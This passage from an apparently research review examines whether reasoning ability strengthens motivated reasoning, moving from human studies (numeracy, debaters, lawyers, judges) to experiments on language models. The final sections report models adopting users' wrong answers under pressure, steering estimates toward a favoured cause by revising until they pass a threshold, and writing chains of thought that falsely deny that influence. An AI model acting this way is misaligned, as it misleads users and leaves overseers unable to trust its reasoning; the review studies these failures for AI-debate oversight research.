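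This is only moderate evidence against the original finding. Connor and colleagues planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half that number. Every participant also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, with no comparison group that skipped this step. Participants averaged 5.37 out of 7 on the numeracy test, so many were near the top of the scale, which makes differences between more and less numerate people harder to detect.

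Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published their criteria for success before collecting data and did not find good evidence for the effect. In some of their results, political bias was the same at all levels of numeracy. In others, it appeared only among people with the very highest numeracy scores, which is not what the theory predicts. Later researchers have described this outcome both as a failure to replicate and as a mixed result.

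The most informative test is in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan and Peters had argued that replications failed because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a panel that recruits Americans by random sampling, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. They tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study. Each participant saw a table with the same numbers as before, but about one of five divisive topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

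Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, and numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the right answer suited their politics (0.111 on the researchers' scale) as when it didn't (0.110). In the original study, numeracy had helped at least twice as much when the answer suited participants' politics.

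On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. When the correct answer was welcome, participants with below-average numeracy were 19 percentage points more likely to get it right, while the rest were only 2 points more likely. This reversal could be chance, because only about 470 people saw the gun-control table. Taxes were the only topic with a pattern like the original one, and that could also be chance. But chance is a much less likely explanation for the result across all five topics, and this study also meets the defenders' main objection.

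Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Americans similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, which is surprising given how partisan the pandemic became in the United States. Stagnaro and colleagues include this study among the failed replications, but because it found no partisan bias, it cannot show whether numerate people are more biased on topics where bias exists.

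In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), participants evaluated two invented studies with opposite results. More numerate participants treated the two more evenly overall, but the data were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that agreed with their views.

Published tallies of the replications differ a good deal. In 2020 Connor and colleagues listed four successes, including Kahan and Peters's own. The others included a study of 1,347 Americans that covered health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage as well as gun control, and a study of 504 Australians on climate change. In 2023 Stagnaro and colleagues listed one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. They left out two of the studies that Connor and colleagues had counted as successes. A tally also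 gives an experiment with 55 people the same weight as one with 2,355.

The question is still open. At a June 2025 conference session, *Motivated Reasoning* (Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, 2025), researchers presented a plan to replicate a 2023 study by Bago and colleagues. That study had suggested that people who reason more elaborately about a question show more motivated reasoning. It concerns how much people think on a given occasion, not how able they are.

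### Separating belief from loyalty

The 2017 experiment cannot show whether party loyalty or prior belief causes people to misread tables about gun bans. Most Democrats expect gun bans to work, so both explanations predict the same mistakes for them. The predictions differ for a Democrat who doubts that gun bans reduce crime. Loyalty would tend to make this person misread tables showing that a ban failed, while prior belief would tend to make them misread tables showing that it worked. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to ask people in advance what they believe about the policy, then look at those whose beliefs conflict with their party's position.

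Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) took this approach in three studies, reported in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. With prior beliefs held constant, party identity still influenced how people judged the evidence, but its influence was no stronger among people with greater reasoning ability. Prior beliefs did influence these people more. This would be expected if, as with Dana and Eli, only careful readers consider whether a surprising result comes from an unreliable study.

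Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. Participants were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed about the policy, and a further 8 points when it suited their politics. Numeracy magnified neither effect. In both papers, then, ability did not strengthen the influence of party, but their results conflict on prior beliefs, so that question remains unsettled.

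Prior beliefs are hard to hold constant. A survey question measures a belief imperfectly, and the effect of whatever it misses can look like an effect of party. The belief may also be the product of earlier motivated reasoning. A partisan who has spent years dismissing unwelcome studies will start the experiment with a firm prior belief, and an analysis that controls for that belief will not count the motivated reasoning that produced it.

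In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues compared people with an ideal reasoner. They recruited 501 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them 16 political statements, half favourable to each party and half of them true. One statement, true at the time, was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Participants estimated the probability that each statement was true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be accurate two times out of three. Later they estimated the probabilities again.

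Bayes' rule gives the correct second answer for each person, whatever their first answer was. In the researchers' example, Jane thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true and then sees the signal TRUE, which is right two-thirds of the time. Her new probability should be (0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3), or 75%. An answer of 80% would be 5 points too high. The calculation starts from her own prior belief, so that belief is not counted as bias.

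Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to end up closer to the right answer. The correlation between test score and distance from the right answer was modest, at −0.20, when the researchers measured distance in percentage points. It was weaker and could have been due to chance when they measured distance as a ratio.

In the same data, high scorers changed their minds more than low scorers after welcome signals and less after unwelcome ones. Their responses were more one-sided but closer to Bayes' rule in both cases, because low scorers moved too little after welcome signals and too far after unwelcome ones. This suggests that high scorers were not more biased. Without the comparison with Bayes' rule, a researcher might have taken the pattern for a sophistication effect and concluded that they were.

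A second study fits this explanation less well. Its lowest scorers changed their minds too little after both welcome and unwelcome signals. Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with 1.5 percentage points more movement after a welcome signal but only 0.5 after an unwelcome one, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. As in the 2017 experiment, ability helped more when the signal was welcome, though the difference was much smaller. Tappin and colleagues still found little evidence that ability magnified political bias, because high scorers' answers were closer to the benchmark overall.

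These participants also had little to reason about. The word FALSE gave them no argument or method to criticize, whereas Taber and Lodge's participants had whole arguments to criticize. If abler people are more biased because they are better at finding objections, this experiment would largely miss that effect.

### Judging news in three countries

Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, tested people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom with harder questions. Participants took a quiz about news on immigration, climate change, inequality and a mixture of science, public health and conspiracy theories. The researchers used survey questions, rather than party affiliation, to find out whether each person was neutral on a topic or leaned to one side. They measured ability with a short test of abstract reasoning and used education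 as a second measure.

More able participants were better at recognizing the truth, whether or not it agreed with their views. Cefala and colleagues define bias as the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome items, and across all topics combined, the size of this gap did not vary with ability. The bias was so large that the benefit of ability matched it only in a comparison between people very low on both measures and people very high on both.

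On the science topic, however, more educated people showed a larger bias. Cefala and colleagues also found that more educated people had stronger opinions on it, so their bias may have been larger because they cared more, rather than because education made them better at defending a view. Separating these explanations would require comparing more and less educated people with equally strong opinions.

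Participants then retook the quiz with a report on each item that was informative but sometimes wrong. People with higher reasoning scores generally made better use of the reports, while those who overrated their performance made less use of them. But participants were less willing to give up an answer that suited their views than one that did not. On the science topic, this reluctance was greater among people with higher reasoning scores.

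Some of that reluctance may be reasonable, since someone who is 90% sure of an answer should keep it even if a report that is right two times out of three contradicts it. People are probably surer of answers that fit their views, and the most able people may be the surest on topics they have read a lot about. Cefala and colleagues conclude that participants discounted unwelcome news, but it is hard to tell whether they discounted it too much from a quiz that records only whether they switched answers.

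### Intelligence and one-sidedness

Outside tasks involving politically charged statistics, studies usually find that intelligence makes little difference to myside bias, the tendency to evaluate and produce arguments in a way that favours one's own side. In one test by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, American students decided whether the United States should ban an unusually dangerous German car, or whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. Students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with higher scores on a college admissions test showed about as much bias as the others.

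That is surprising, because intelligent people avoid many other reasoning errors, such as the one in the bat-and-ball problem. A possible reason is that the car question gives no hint that something is wrong. Each student saw only one version, and an opinion about one car looks reasonable until someone asks about the other.

Intelligence does not help people notice their own biases either. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the belief that other people are more prone to bias than oneself. More intelligent participants had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. Part of their confidence may have been justified, because most of them would do better than average on some kinds of problem. But people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves.

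These studies show that intelligence gives people little protection against one-sided reasoning, but they do not show that it makes people more one-sided. The participants were mostly university students, whose ability varies less than that of the general population, so the studies could have missed a modest relationship in either direction.

### How the three predictions fare in people

If more able people were generally more biased, Stagnaro and colleagues should have found that pattern. Cefala and colleagues' result across all topics is also evidence against it. The pattern may exist on particular topics, such as science in their quiz, where able people also have the strongest opinions. But nobody has found a reliable way to predict which topics will show it, and researchers who test several topics can expect to see it occasionally by chance.

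That somewhat supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion of giving more weight to better judges in a debate. Suppose one judge is right 60% of the time when the truth is what they want to believe and 50% when it is not, while a more able judge is right 70% and 60% of the time. The more able judge is the better choice in both cases. But a debater arguing for the side that the judge prefers still has an advantage of ten percentage points, the same as with the weaker judge, so anyone choosing able judges would still need to find out what they already believe.

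This research has barely tested the prediction that abler people defend a biased conclusion more convincingly. Participants chose between two answers, rated a test or gave a probability, and none of the experiments on numeracy required anyone to persuade another person. In the 2017 experiment, numerate partisans stood out when the right answer was the one they wanted, so their skill was in finding the truth. When the right answer was unwelcome, they mostly made the same mistake as everyone else, and the researchers did not collect their reasons for it. The result therefore does not show that clever people can explain away evidence, although people often describe it that way. People who argue or judge for a living provide a more direct test.

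The evidence mostly suggests that people with greater reasoning ability resist correction less. They came closer to Bayes' rule in Tappin and colleagues' experiments, and they generally learned more from the reports in the news quiz, except on the science topic. People can also criticize a correction and still change their minds. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They were more critical of the research than other participants were, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Recording only their criticisms would have made them look much more stubborn than they were.

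## Field studies of human debaters, lawyers and judges

Unlike survey respondents, who usually speak only for themselves, debaters and lawyers argue for sides others have chosen for them. Judges must decide between parties impartially. AI systems would have similar roles in a debate. Studying people in these roles can show how arguing affects the arguer's own beliefs and whether practice at judging protects against bias.

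### Debaters who persuade themselves

In competitive debating, organisers announce a motion and randomly assign teams to argue for or against it. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions to find out whether they came to believe their assigned side. Because the assignment was random, the two groups had the same prior beliefs on average, so prior beliefs cannot explain a later difference between them. The studies of party loyalty could not rule out that explanation as convincingly.

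The main measure was a set of factual statements, each of which would help one side if true. In one debate, for example, the motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

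Debaters might have favored their own side in the survey without believing their answers, so the researchers gave more accurate answers a higher chance of winning a cash prize. That chance was 1 − (t − p)², where p is the probability the debater gave and t is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Debaters had the best chance of winning if they reported what they believed. For example, someone who is 60% sure has a 76% chance of winning if they say 60%, but a 72% chance if they say 80%.

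Debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates in other rooms. This measured how strong they thought the case was, regardless of how they rated their own skill. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Before they knew the motion, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers were 7.2 percentage points apart, each group leaning towards the facts that suited its side. They also differed by 5.9 points in their confidence in the proposing side's case, but hardly at all in their gifts to charity. The average effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, and it varied a lot by topic. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism,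 but on a few motions there was no sign of a gap.

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros at the two online competitions did not clearly narrow the gap in factual beliefs. The adjudicators, who score the debates and have no side to defend, answered the same questions more accurately, which gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with 65 to 66% for the debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the adjudicators to predict the debaters' answers. The adjudicators expected a gap of 10.5 points at the online competitions, where the actual gap was 7.8. Experienced people in debating evidently know that debaters have this bias, but that knowledge has not eliminated it.

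### What an hour of debate changed

Hearing the other side did little to undo the effect. The gap in factual beliefs fell from 7.2 points to 5.1 after the debate, but that drop could be due to chance. The study was probably large enough to detect a halving of the gap, but it could have missed a smaller reduction. The gap in confidence rose by about one point, which could also be due to chance. About 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained at the end of the online competitions' preliminary rounds, on the second day.

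This was not because the debaters had ignored their opponents. At the online competitions, they could think of an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. Their factual beliefs also leaned less towards their own politics, by 1.4 points after the debates compared with 4.6 before, though each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics, so the exchange may have moderated the opinions they arrived with, but not the ones their assigned role was still reinforcing.

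More experienced debaters persuaded themselves less about the facts. Before the debate, the gap was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience and 10 points among the rest. The difference between debaters with more and less success at past tournaments was nearly as large. Neither experience nor success made a clear difference to the gap in confidence.

If skill at arguing made people more biased, the successful debaters should have had the larger gap. This is only indirect evidence about the sophistication effect, because tournament success does not measure general reasoning ability, and nearly everyone at these competitions was probably well above average in that ability. People who keep debating for years may also have been less prone to the bias from the start. The researchers reported these comparisons only for beliefs before the debate, so the results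 do not show whether skilled debaters were harder to correct.

### Lawyers and law students

Lawyers often seem too confident in their clients' cases, but they may simply choose clients they believe in. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying moot court competitions, in which students at four American law schools argued mock appeals for randomly assigned sides. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their own side.

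Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found the bias in a classroom exercise within 40 minutes of giving law students their roles. The students had to predict the outcome of the argument, and the bias was no smaller when they were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral outlook than advocacy.

One possible cause is that people preparing a case think mostly of arguments for their own side, then forget to correct for this when judging the case. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Engel and Glöckner's *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (2014) discusses two other causes. People may reason towards the conclusion that their role seems to require, which is motivated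 reasoning in Kunda's sense. Or they may unintentionally fit the evidence into a coherent story that happens to favour their side. Data from earlier experiments fitted a model in which both happen at once. The second process does not depend on wanting anything, so it is easier to imagine in a language model.

In *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) studied advocacy with almost all the arguing removed. In the first of their ten experiments, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for stealing $1.5 million, and were told whether he had done it. They then played a game as his prosecutor or his defence lawyer. Defence lawyers "disproved" evidence by pressing the space bar to remove the word "guilty" from under his photograph, and prosecutors removed the word "innocent" in the same way.

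Across the ten experiments, with 3,104 people, merely paying participants to advocate changed their beliefs about character, guilt and punishment, even when they could earn money for accurate beliefs. Professional lawyers showed the bias too, although they are taught that they can argue for a client and keep an unbiased view of the case. A one-sided search for arguments cannot fully explain the bias, because it also appeared when the task was pressing a space bar, which requires no arguments.

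It is less clear whether believing a case makes someone better at arguing it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs happened to match their assigned side, but the evidence was weak. Eigen and Listokin found that legal writing instructors judged more overconfident students to be worse advocates. The two results may be compatible. Schwardmann and colleagues compared each debater's performance on different motions, which controls for general skill. Eigen and Listokin's result seems to come from comparing different students, and weaker students may be less persuasive and worse at seeing the faults in their case. Neither study had strong and weak advocates defend the same wrong answer, so neither shows whether more able people defend a biased conclusion more convincingly.

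### Judges and politically charged cases

Kahan's numeracy experiment is the best-known evidence for the sophistication effect, but he also led a study in which professionals resisted political bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two invented cases to 253 sitting American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

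In one case, the law forbade leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the United States illegally. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. The law was the same for both, so the defendants' identity should not have mattered.

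Whether the case involved aid workers or construction workers made a large difference to how the public ruled. Among people who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The other case was about a police officer who had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that this was illegal. The centre supported abortion in one version of the case and opposed it in the other.

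The next table combines the two cases. It shows how many percentage points likelier people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their cultural outlook:

| | Estimated bias | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 6 |
| Law students | 12 | 14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | 14 |
| Judges | −5 | 12 |

The judges' result was about 20 times more probable if they had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only about three times more probable than if they had a bias of 5 points, so a small bias remains possible. Most judges and lawyers agreed on the right ruling in each case, while the public was often close to evenly split. In the leak case, more than 80% of lawyers found a violation whatever their outlook and whichever centre was involved, so a bias would have been hard to detect. The water case was a better test of the lawyers. Between 25% and 40% of them found a violation,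 depending on their outlook and the version of the case, and the differences did not follow the public's political pattern.

Kahan and colleagues found some support in a 1999 study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, who asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The students' political views influenced whether they would admit the research as evidence, but the judges' views did not. Both groups' views influenced how much weight they gave the research in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional. That question partly depends on values, so disagreement about it is not necessarily bias.

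### Judges and sympathetic litigants

Other experiments suggest that judges are easier to sway. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges hypothetical cases on subjects such as illegal immigration, medical marijuana, strip searches and credit card debt, to test whether the judges' feelings about the people involved affected their rulings. They concluded that judges cannot fully set such feelings aside, though most judges say they can. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, for example, said at her confirmation hearing that even in very close cases "it's law all the way down".

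Kahan and colleagues doubted that the judges had bent the law very far. In the marijuana case, the statute required a serious or debilitating condition. The sympathetic defendant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures that were not debilitating, so a judge with no sympathy for either could have treated them differently. But Kahan and colleagues accepted that some other results could fairly be read as judges bending the law. In *Why Choose?*, the legal scholar Terry Maroney found the experiments strong evidence that liking or disliking someone can sway a ruling that should depend on the law alone. Maroney objected, though, to treating emotion and reason as opposites to choose between.

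Both sets of findings can be right, because the experiments measured different things. Kahan and colleagues looked for disagreement between judges with opposing outlooks, so their measure of bias would not detect a sympathy that all judges share. Wistrich and colleagues looked for that kind of sympathy. Opposing political biases might balance out on a panel of judges, but adding judges would not remove a shared sympathy.

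### General ability and trained judgment

Judges are probably better reasoners than most people. Kahan and colleagues cite a study in which about 250 state judges averaged 1.23 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with about 0.65 for the general population. If reasoning ability on its own made people more politically biased, the judges should have been more divided than the public over the water containers.

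Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained eye for the features of a case that matter. They compare it to how strong chess players recognise a good position from thousands of hours of experience, without having to calculate further ahead than other players. On this account, an experienced judge notices that the containers are useful and refillable, and gives little thought to who left them there. Law students have only begun to acquire this skill, which would explain why their estimated bias fell between the public's and the lawyers'. But the estimate for students has a wide margin of error, and judges also differ from the public in age, career and how they were selected, so training may not be the only cause.

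The same participants also rated the seriousness of various risks, including climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. Judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines, much as the public did. The judges were equally able in both tasks, so general ability cannot explain why they agreed about the law but not about the risks. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects judgment only within the profession's own field. That may be right, but the risk questions measured existing opinions and gave no new evidence to evaluate. As with the surveys of the public, the judges may have disagreed because they had read different things. A better test would give them unfamiliar evidence from outside the law.

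How well legal training protects against bias seems to depend on the lawyer's role. Lawyers showed no clear political bias when Kahan and colleagues asked them to rule on a case, but Melnikoff and Strohminger found that lawyers' beliefs shifted when they had a side to argue. The two studies looked at different biases, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that someone who has just argued for one side should not then judge the dispute, however well trained they are.

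This affects how to give better judges more weight, as Irving and colleagues suggest. A judge's experience with the kind of question in dispute may be a better basis for that weight than its score on a general reasoning test, since a language model can improve at general reasoning without gaining that experience. Kahan and colleagues' account also implies that experts develop trained judgment by reviewing their successes and failures. Judges would get little of this feedback on questions whose answers they have no other way to check, which is where debate is most needed.

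## Experiments that add a reason for bias to an AI model's prompt

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a law student's beliefs start to shift once the student is given a side to argue. Researchers can therefore use the paired-prompt test to detect even a small bias in a model. The detail they add to the prompt may be outside pressure, such as a user's opinion, or something that matters only if the model has preferences.

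### A user's opinion

Feng and colleagues tested six models using hints like the one about Saturn. About 3,100 of the questions had a correct answer, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, and about as many did not, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Each model answered both directly and after reasoning step by step. For the questions with a correct answer, the table shows how often a model switched to a wrong option that the user had suggested, both when its original answer was right and when it was wrong.

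| Model | Originally right: direct answer | Originally right: reasons first | Originally wrong: direct answer | Originally wrong: reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.08% | 17.23% | 25.23% | 45.26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.94% | 14.48% | 43.14% | 25.40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.08% | 23.92% | 61.43% | 26.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.54% | 25.07% | 72.57% | 34.88% |
| o3-mini | 5.45% | 1.33% | 13.35% | 6.96% |
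| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.29% | 8.19% | 53.82% | 20.02% |

As with the professor's suggestions, reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini were probably the two most capable models, and reasoning helped only one of them, so the results do not suggest that its effect depends on a model's capability. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before every answer, so it presumably reasoned privately to some extent even when the prompt asked for a direct answer, and the table may understate how much reasoning helped it.

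All six models gave in more often on questions without a correct answer. Some of these concessions may be harmless, since there is less reason to stick to a first view of a moral dilemma than to the answer to an arithmetic problem.

Feng and colleagues also examined what three of the models wrote when they reasoned and still chose the suggested answer. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported another option, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Invented facts and faulty calculations were less common. An attentive reader could notice an abrupt switch, so much of this reasoning defended the answer poorly. On questions without a correct answer, the models mostly listed the suggested option's advantages and left out its drawbacks, which is harder to spot. The length, vocabulary, sentence structure and emotional tone of the reasoning hardly changed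 when the prompt contained a hint, so a simple filter would not find the affected answers.

### Newer models under pressure

All six models were more than a year old when this study came out in March 2026, and current models are far more capable. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Value Leakage* (2026) that recent models often ignore hints altogether, which makes hints a less useful test.

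Recent models still give in to some kinds of pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests of five newer models on questions about images. The models read clocks, answered yes or no about pathology images, solved mathematics problems with diagrams, and answered questions that invited racial stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own. A user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, including a flat statement, an appeal to authority and a claim that other people agreed. The user did this either along with the question or after the model had answered.

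The next table shows how often each model adopted the user's wrong answer, averaged over the five kinds of pressure.

| Model | Accuracy without pressure | Gave in: pressure came with the question | Gave in: pressure came after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67% | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 65% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 55% | 43% | 44% |
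| Mistral Small 4 | 46% | 60% | 54% |

When the pressure came with the question, the more accurate a model was, the less often it gave in. The choice of questions could explain part of this, because a weaker model's right answers include more lucky guesses, which it has less basis to defend. But the order was the same on 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly. On those questions, the rate at which models gave in during their reasoning ranged from 6% for Gemini to 55% for Mistral. Five models from five developers are too few to separate ability from other differences in training, but the pattern is the reverse of a sophistication effect. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on one set of hard mathematics problems, where stronger models followed wrong hints more often, possibly because constructing a plausible route to a wrong answer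 takes skill.

Results also varied widely by subject. When the question included the pressure, the models' reasoning followed the user's claim 64% of the time on pathology, 42% on mathematics and 16% on the stereotype questions. When the user instead disagreed after a first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 76% to 96% on pathology, but this kind of pressure was generally less effective than pressure in the question on the other three subjects. A model can recheck a calculation, but it may have little basis for rejecting a confident claim about a faint feature in a tissue sample. Some deference on pathology may therefore be reasonable, although the user was always wrong in these tests.

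Reasoning length correlated only weakly with sycophancy, and the direction of the correlation differed between models. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' result, because they compared some reasoning with none, whereas the newer models always reasoned. Models may also reason for longer on questions that are hard for them, which would hide any benefit of the extra reasoning.

Islam and colleagues then tested whether the slanted reasoning caused the wrong answers. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the user's claim in the prompt and had the model answer again. In mathematics, 79.2% of the wrong answers changed back to the right one, compared with 31.4% in pathology. The written reasoning seems to determine most answers in mathematics, though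 giving a model a full correct derivation is close to giving it the solution. In pathology, the model usually still agreed with the user's claim, even when given its own correct reasoning.

### The donation bet

Betley and colleagues looked for bias that comes from a model's own preferences. In their main test, they asked for estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The test works as follows:

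1. The researchers ask the plain question many times and use the median answer as a threshold, so about half of the plain answers fall on each side of it.
2. They ask again, adding that the user has a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above the threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. The prompt still asks for the most accurate estimate.
3. They repeat this with the good and bad causes swapped.

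Let p be the share of answers that send the money to the good cause, averaged over the two versions of the bet. The measure of bias is then

bias = 2(p − 0.5).

The bias is 0 for a model unaffected by the bet (p = 0.5) and 1 for a model that always helps the good cause. It also estimates the fraction of answers the bet affected. Suppose the bet makes a fraction b of the answers help the good cause, and the rest split evenly. Then p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2(p − 0.5), which is the formula for bias. If 90% of answers help the good cause, the bias is 0.8, as though the bet had steered 80% of them.

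The researchers have to swap the causes because models tend to move their estimates towards any number in the prompt. A high threshold raises the estimates in both versions of the bet, so its effect cancels out when the researchers average the two versions.

Betley and colleagues used nine questions and collected 1,800 answers to the bet from each model. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the leading models, at 0.16, meaning that about 58% of its answers helped the good cause.

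These results don't rank the models by how well they resist bias, because GPT-5.6 may have a weaker preference between good and bad causes and so have had less to resist. The researchers also developed the test on Claude models, which probably made Claude look worse in comparison. The results show no simple relationship between bias and ability. Newer models from Qwen and Kimi were less biased than their predecessors, but Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the newest models and among the most biased.

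### Revising an estimate until it fits

The chains of thought show how some of the bias arises. In one case, an estimate below the threshold of 40 million spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 450 spots per giraffe, which gave 54 million. It then tried 400, 350 and 300, which gave 48, 41 and 36 million, and stopped there. In its reasoning, it had called both 48 million and 41 million honest answers.

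The homeowner did something similar by stopping at the first valuation they liked. The last step looks sound on its own, but the full sequence is more suspicious because each revision moves towards the favoured side and the revisions stop soon after reaching it.

Claude Opus 4.7 followed the same pattern across the nine questions. When a high answer helped the good cause, its typical estimate rose during the reasoning from 8% to 12% above the threshold. When a low answer helped, its typical estimate fell from the threshold to 12% below it. For some other models, such as Qwen3.6, estimates differed between the two versions of the bet from the start, and further reasoning did not widen the gap.

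### Denying the influence

Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote in their chains of thought that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause. In one estimate of giraffe spots, Qwen3.6 calculated how few spots per animal would put the total below the threshold, rejected that number as too low and chose a higher one. Claude models more often wrote that they would ignore the bet and give an honest figure.

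The researchers could not tell which answers were biased, because an unbiased model would also give the answer that helps the good cause half the time. But they could calculate the minimum number of times the model falsely denied being influenced by the bet. Suppose 90 of 100 answers help the good cause, so the bet steered about 80 of them and the other 10 helped it by chance. If the model denies any influence in its reasoning for 60 of the 90, at most 10 of those denials can belong to unbiased answers, so at least 50 must be false.

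By this method, the Claude models denied the bet's influence for a large share of their biased answers. Companies usually release only a summary of a closed model's chain of thought, but the researchers also examined the full text for Claude Opus 4.8. Almost all of the full chains denied the influence, and none admitted it. The summaries looked more candid, probably because they sometimes linked the threshold to a revision when the full text did not. The final answers that users see rarely mentioned the bet's influence, regardless of the model.

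These denials bear on whether more capable models defend a bias more convincingly. When Betley and colleagues hid all the numbers and had GPT-5.4 look for signs of influence, it was generally worst at finding them in the reasoning of recent Claude and Kimi models. But hiding the numbers removes the clearest clue, because anyone who sees an estimate fall until it passes the threshold has good reason to doubt the denial. The experiment also did not compare stronger and weaker models defending the same biased estimate.

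A model may falsely deny bias without lying. The researchers counted statements such as "I should ignore the bet" as denials, but such a statement may express an intention that the model failed to carry out. A model that tries to be fair and cannot detect its own failure would be closer to a motivated reasoner than to a liar. Alternatively, training may have penalized admissions of bias, so the model learned to leave them out. The text would look much the same in both cases, so measuring the model's internal activity could help distinguish them.

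### Whether more effort helps

In most of the models, answers with longer reasoning were less biased, partly because of when the models stop. Most models finish sooner when their first estimate favours the good cause, and otherwise reason for longer and make more estimates, so short chains of reasoning include more of the favourable starts. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, ended on the good side 92% of the time after a favourable first estimate and 48% after an unfavourable one. Short chains would therefore look more biased even if extra reasoning did nothing to reduce bias.

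The effort setting allows a better comparison, because the researchers choose it before the model makes any estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were less biased at maximum effort than at high effort. Extra reasoning therefore probably reduces this bias, though it did not eliminate it.

In every model, the final answer was more biased than the first estimate in the chain of thought. This is partly because early estimates are widely scattered, so a slight lean puts only a few more of them on the good side. As the reasoning continues, the estimates cluster, and the same lean puts many more of them there. In Claude Opus 4.7, the lean itself also grew, so reasoning can increase a bias within a single answer even if a higher effort setting reduces it on average.

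Betley and colleagues found a clearer effect of effort when they asked models to make random choices. They had each model rate 100 leisure activities, then asked it in new conversations to pick at random between two of them for a group of friends. At lower effort settings, where they often wrote no reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured the activities they had rated highly, but they showed no such bias at maximum effort.

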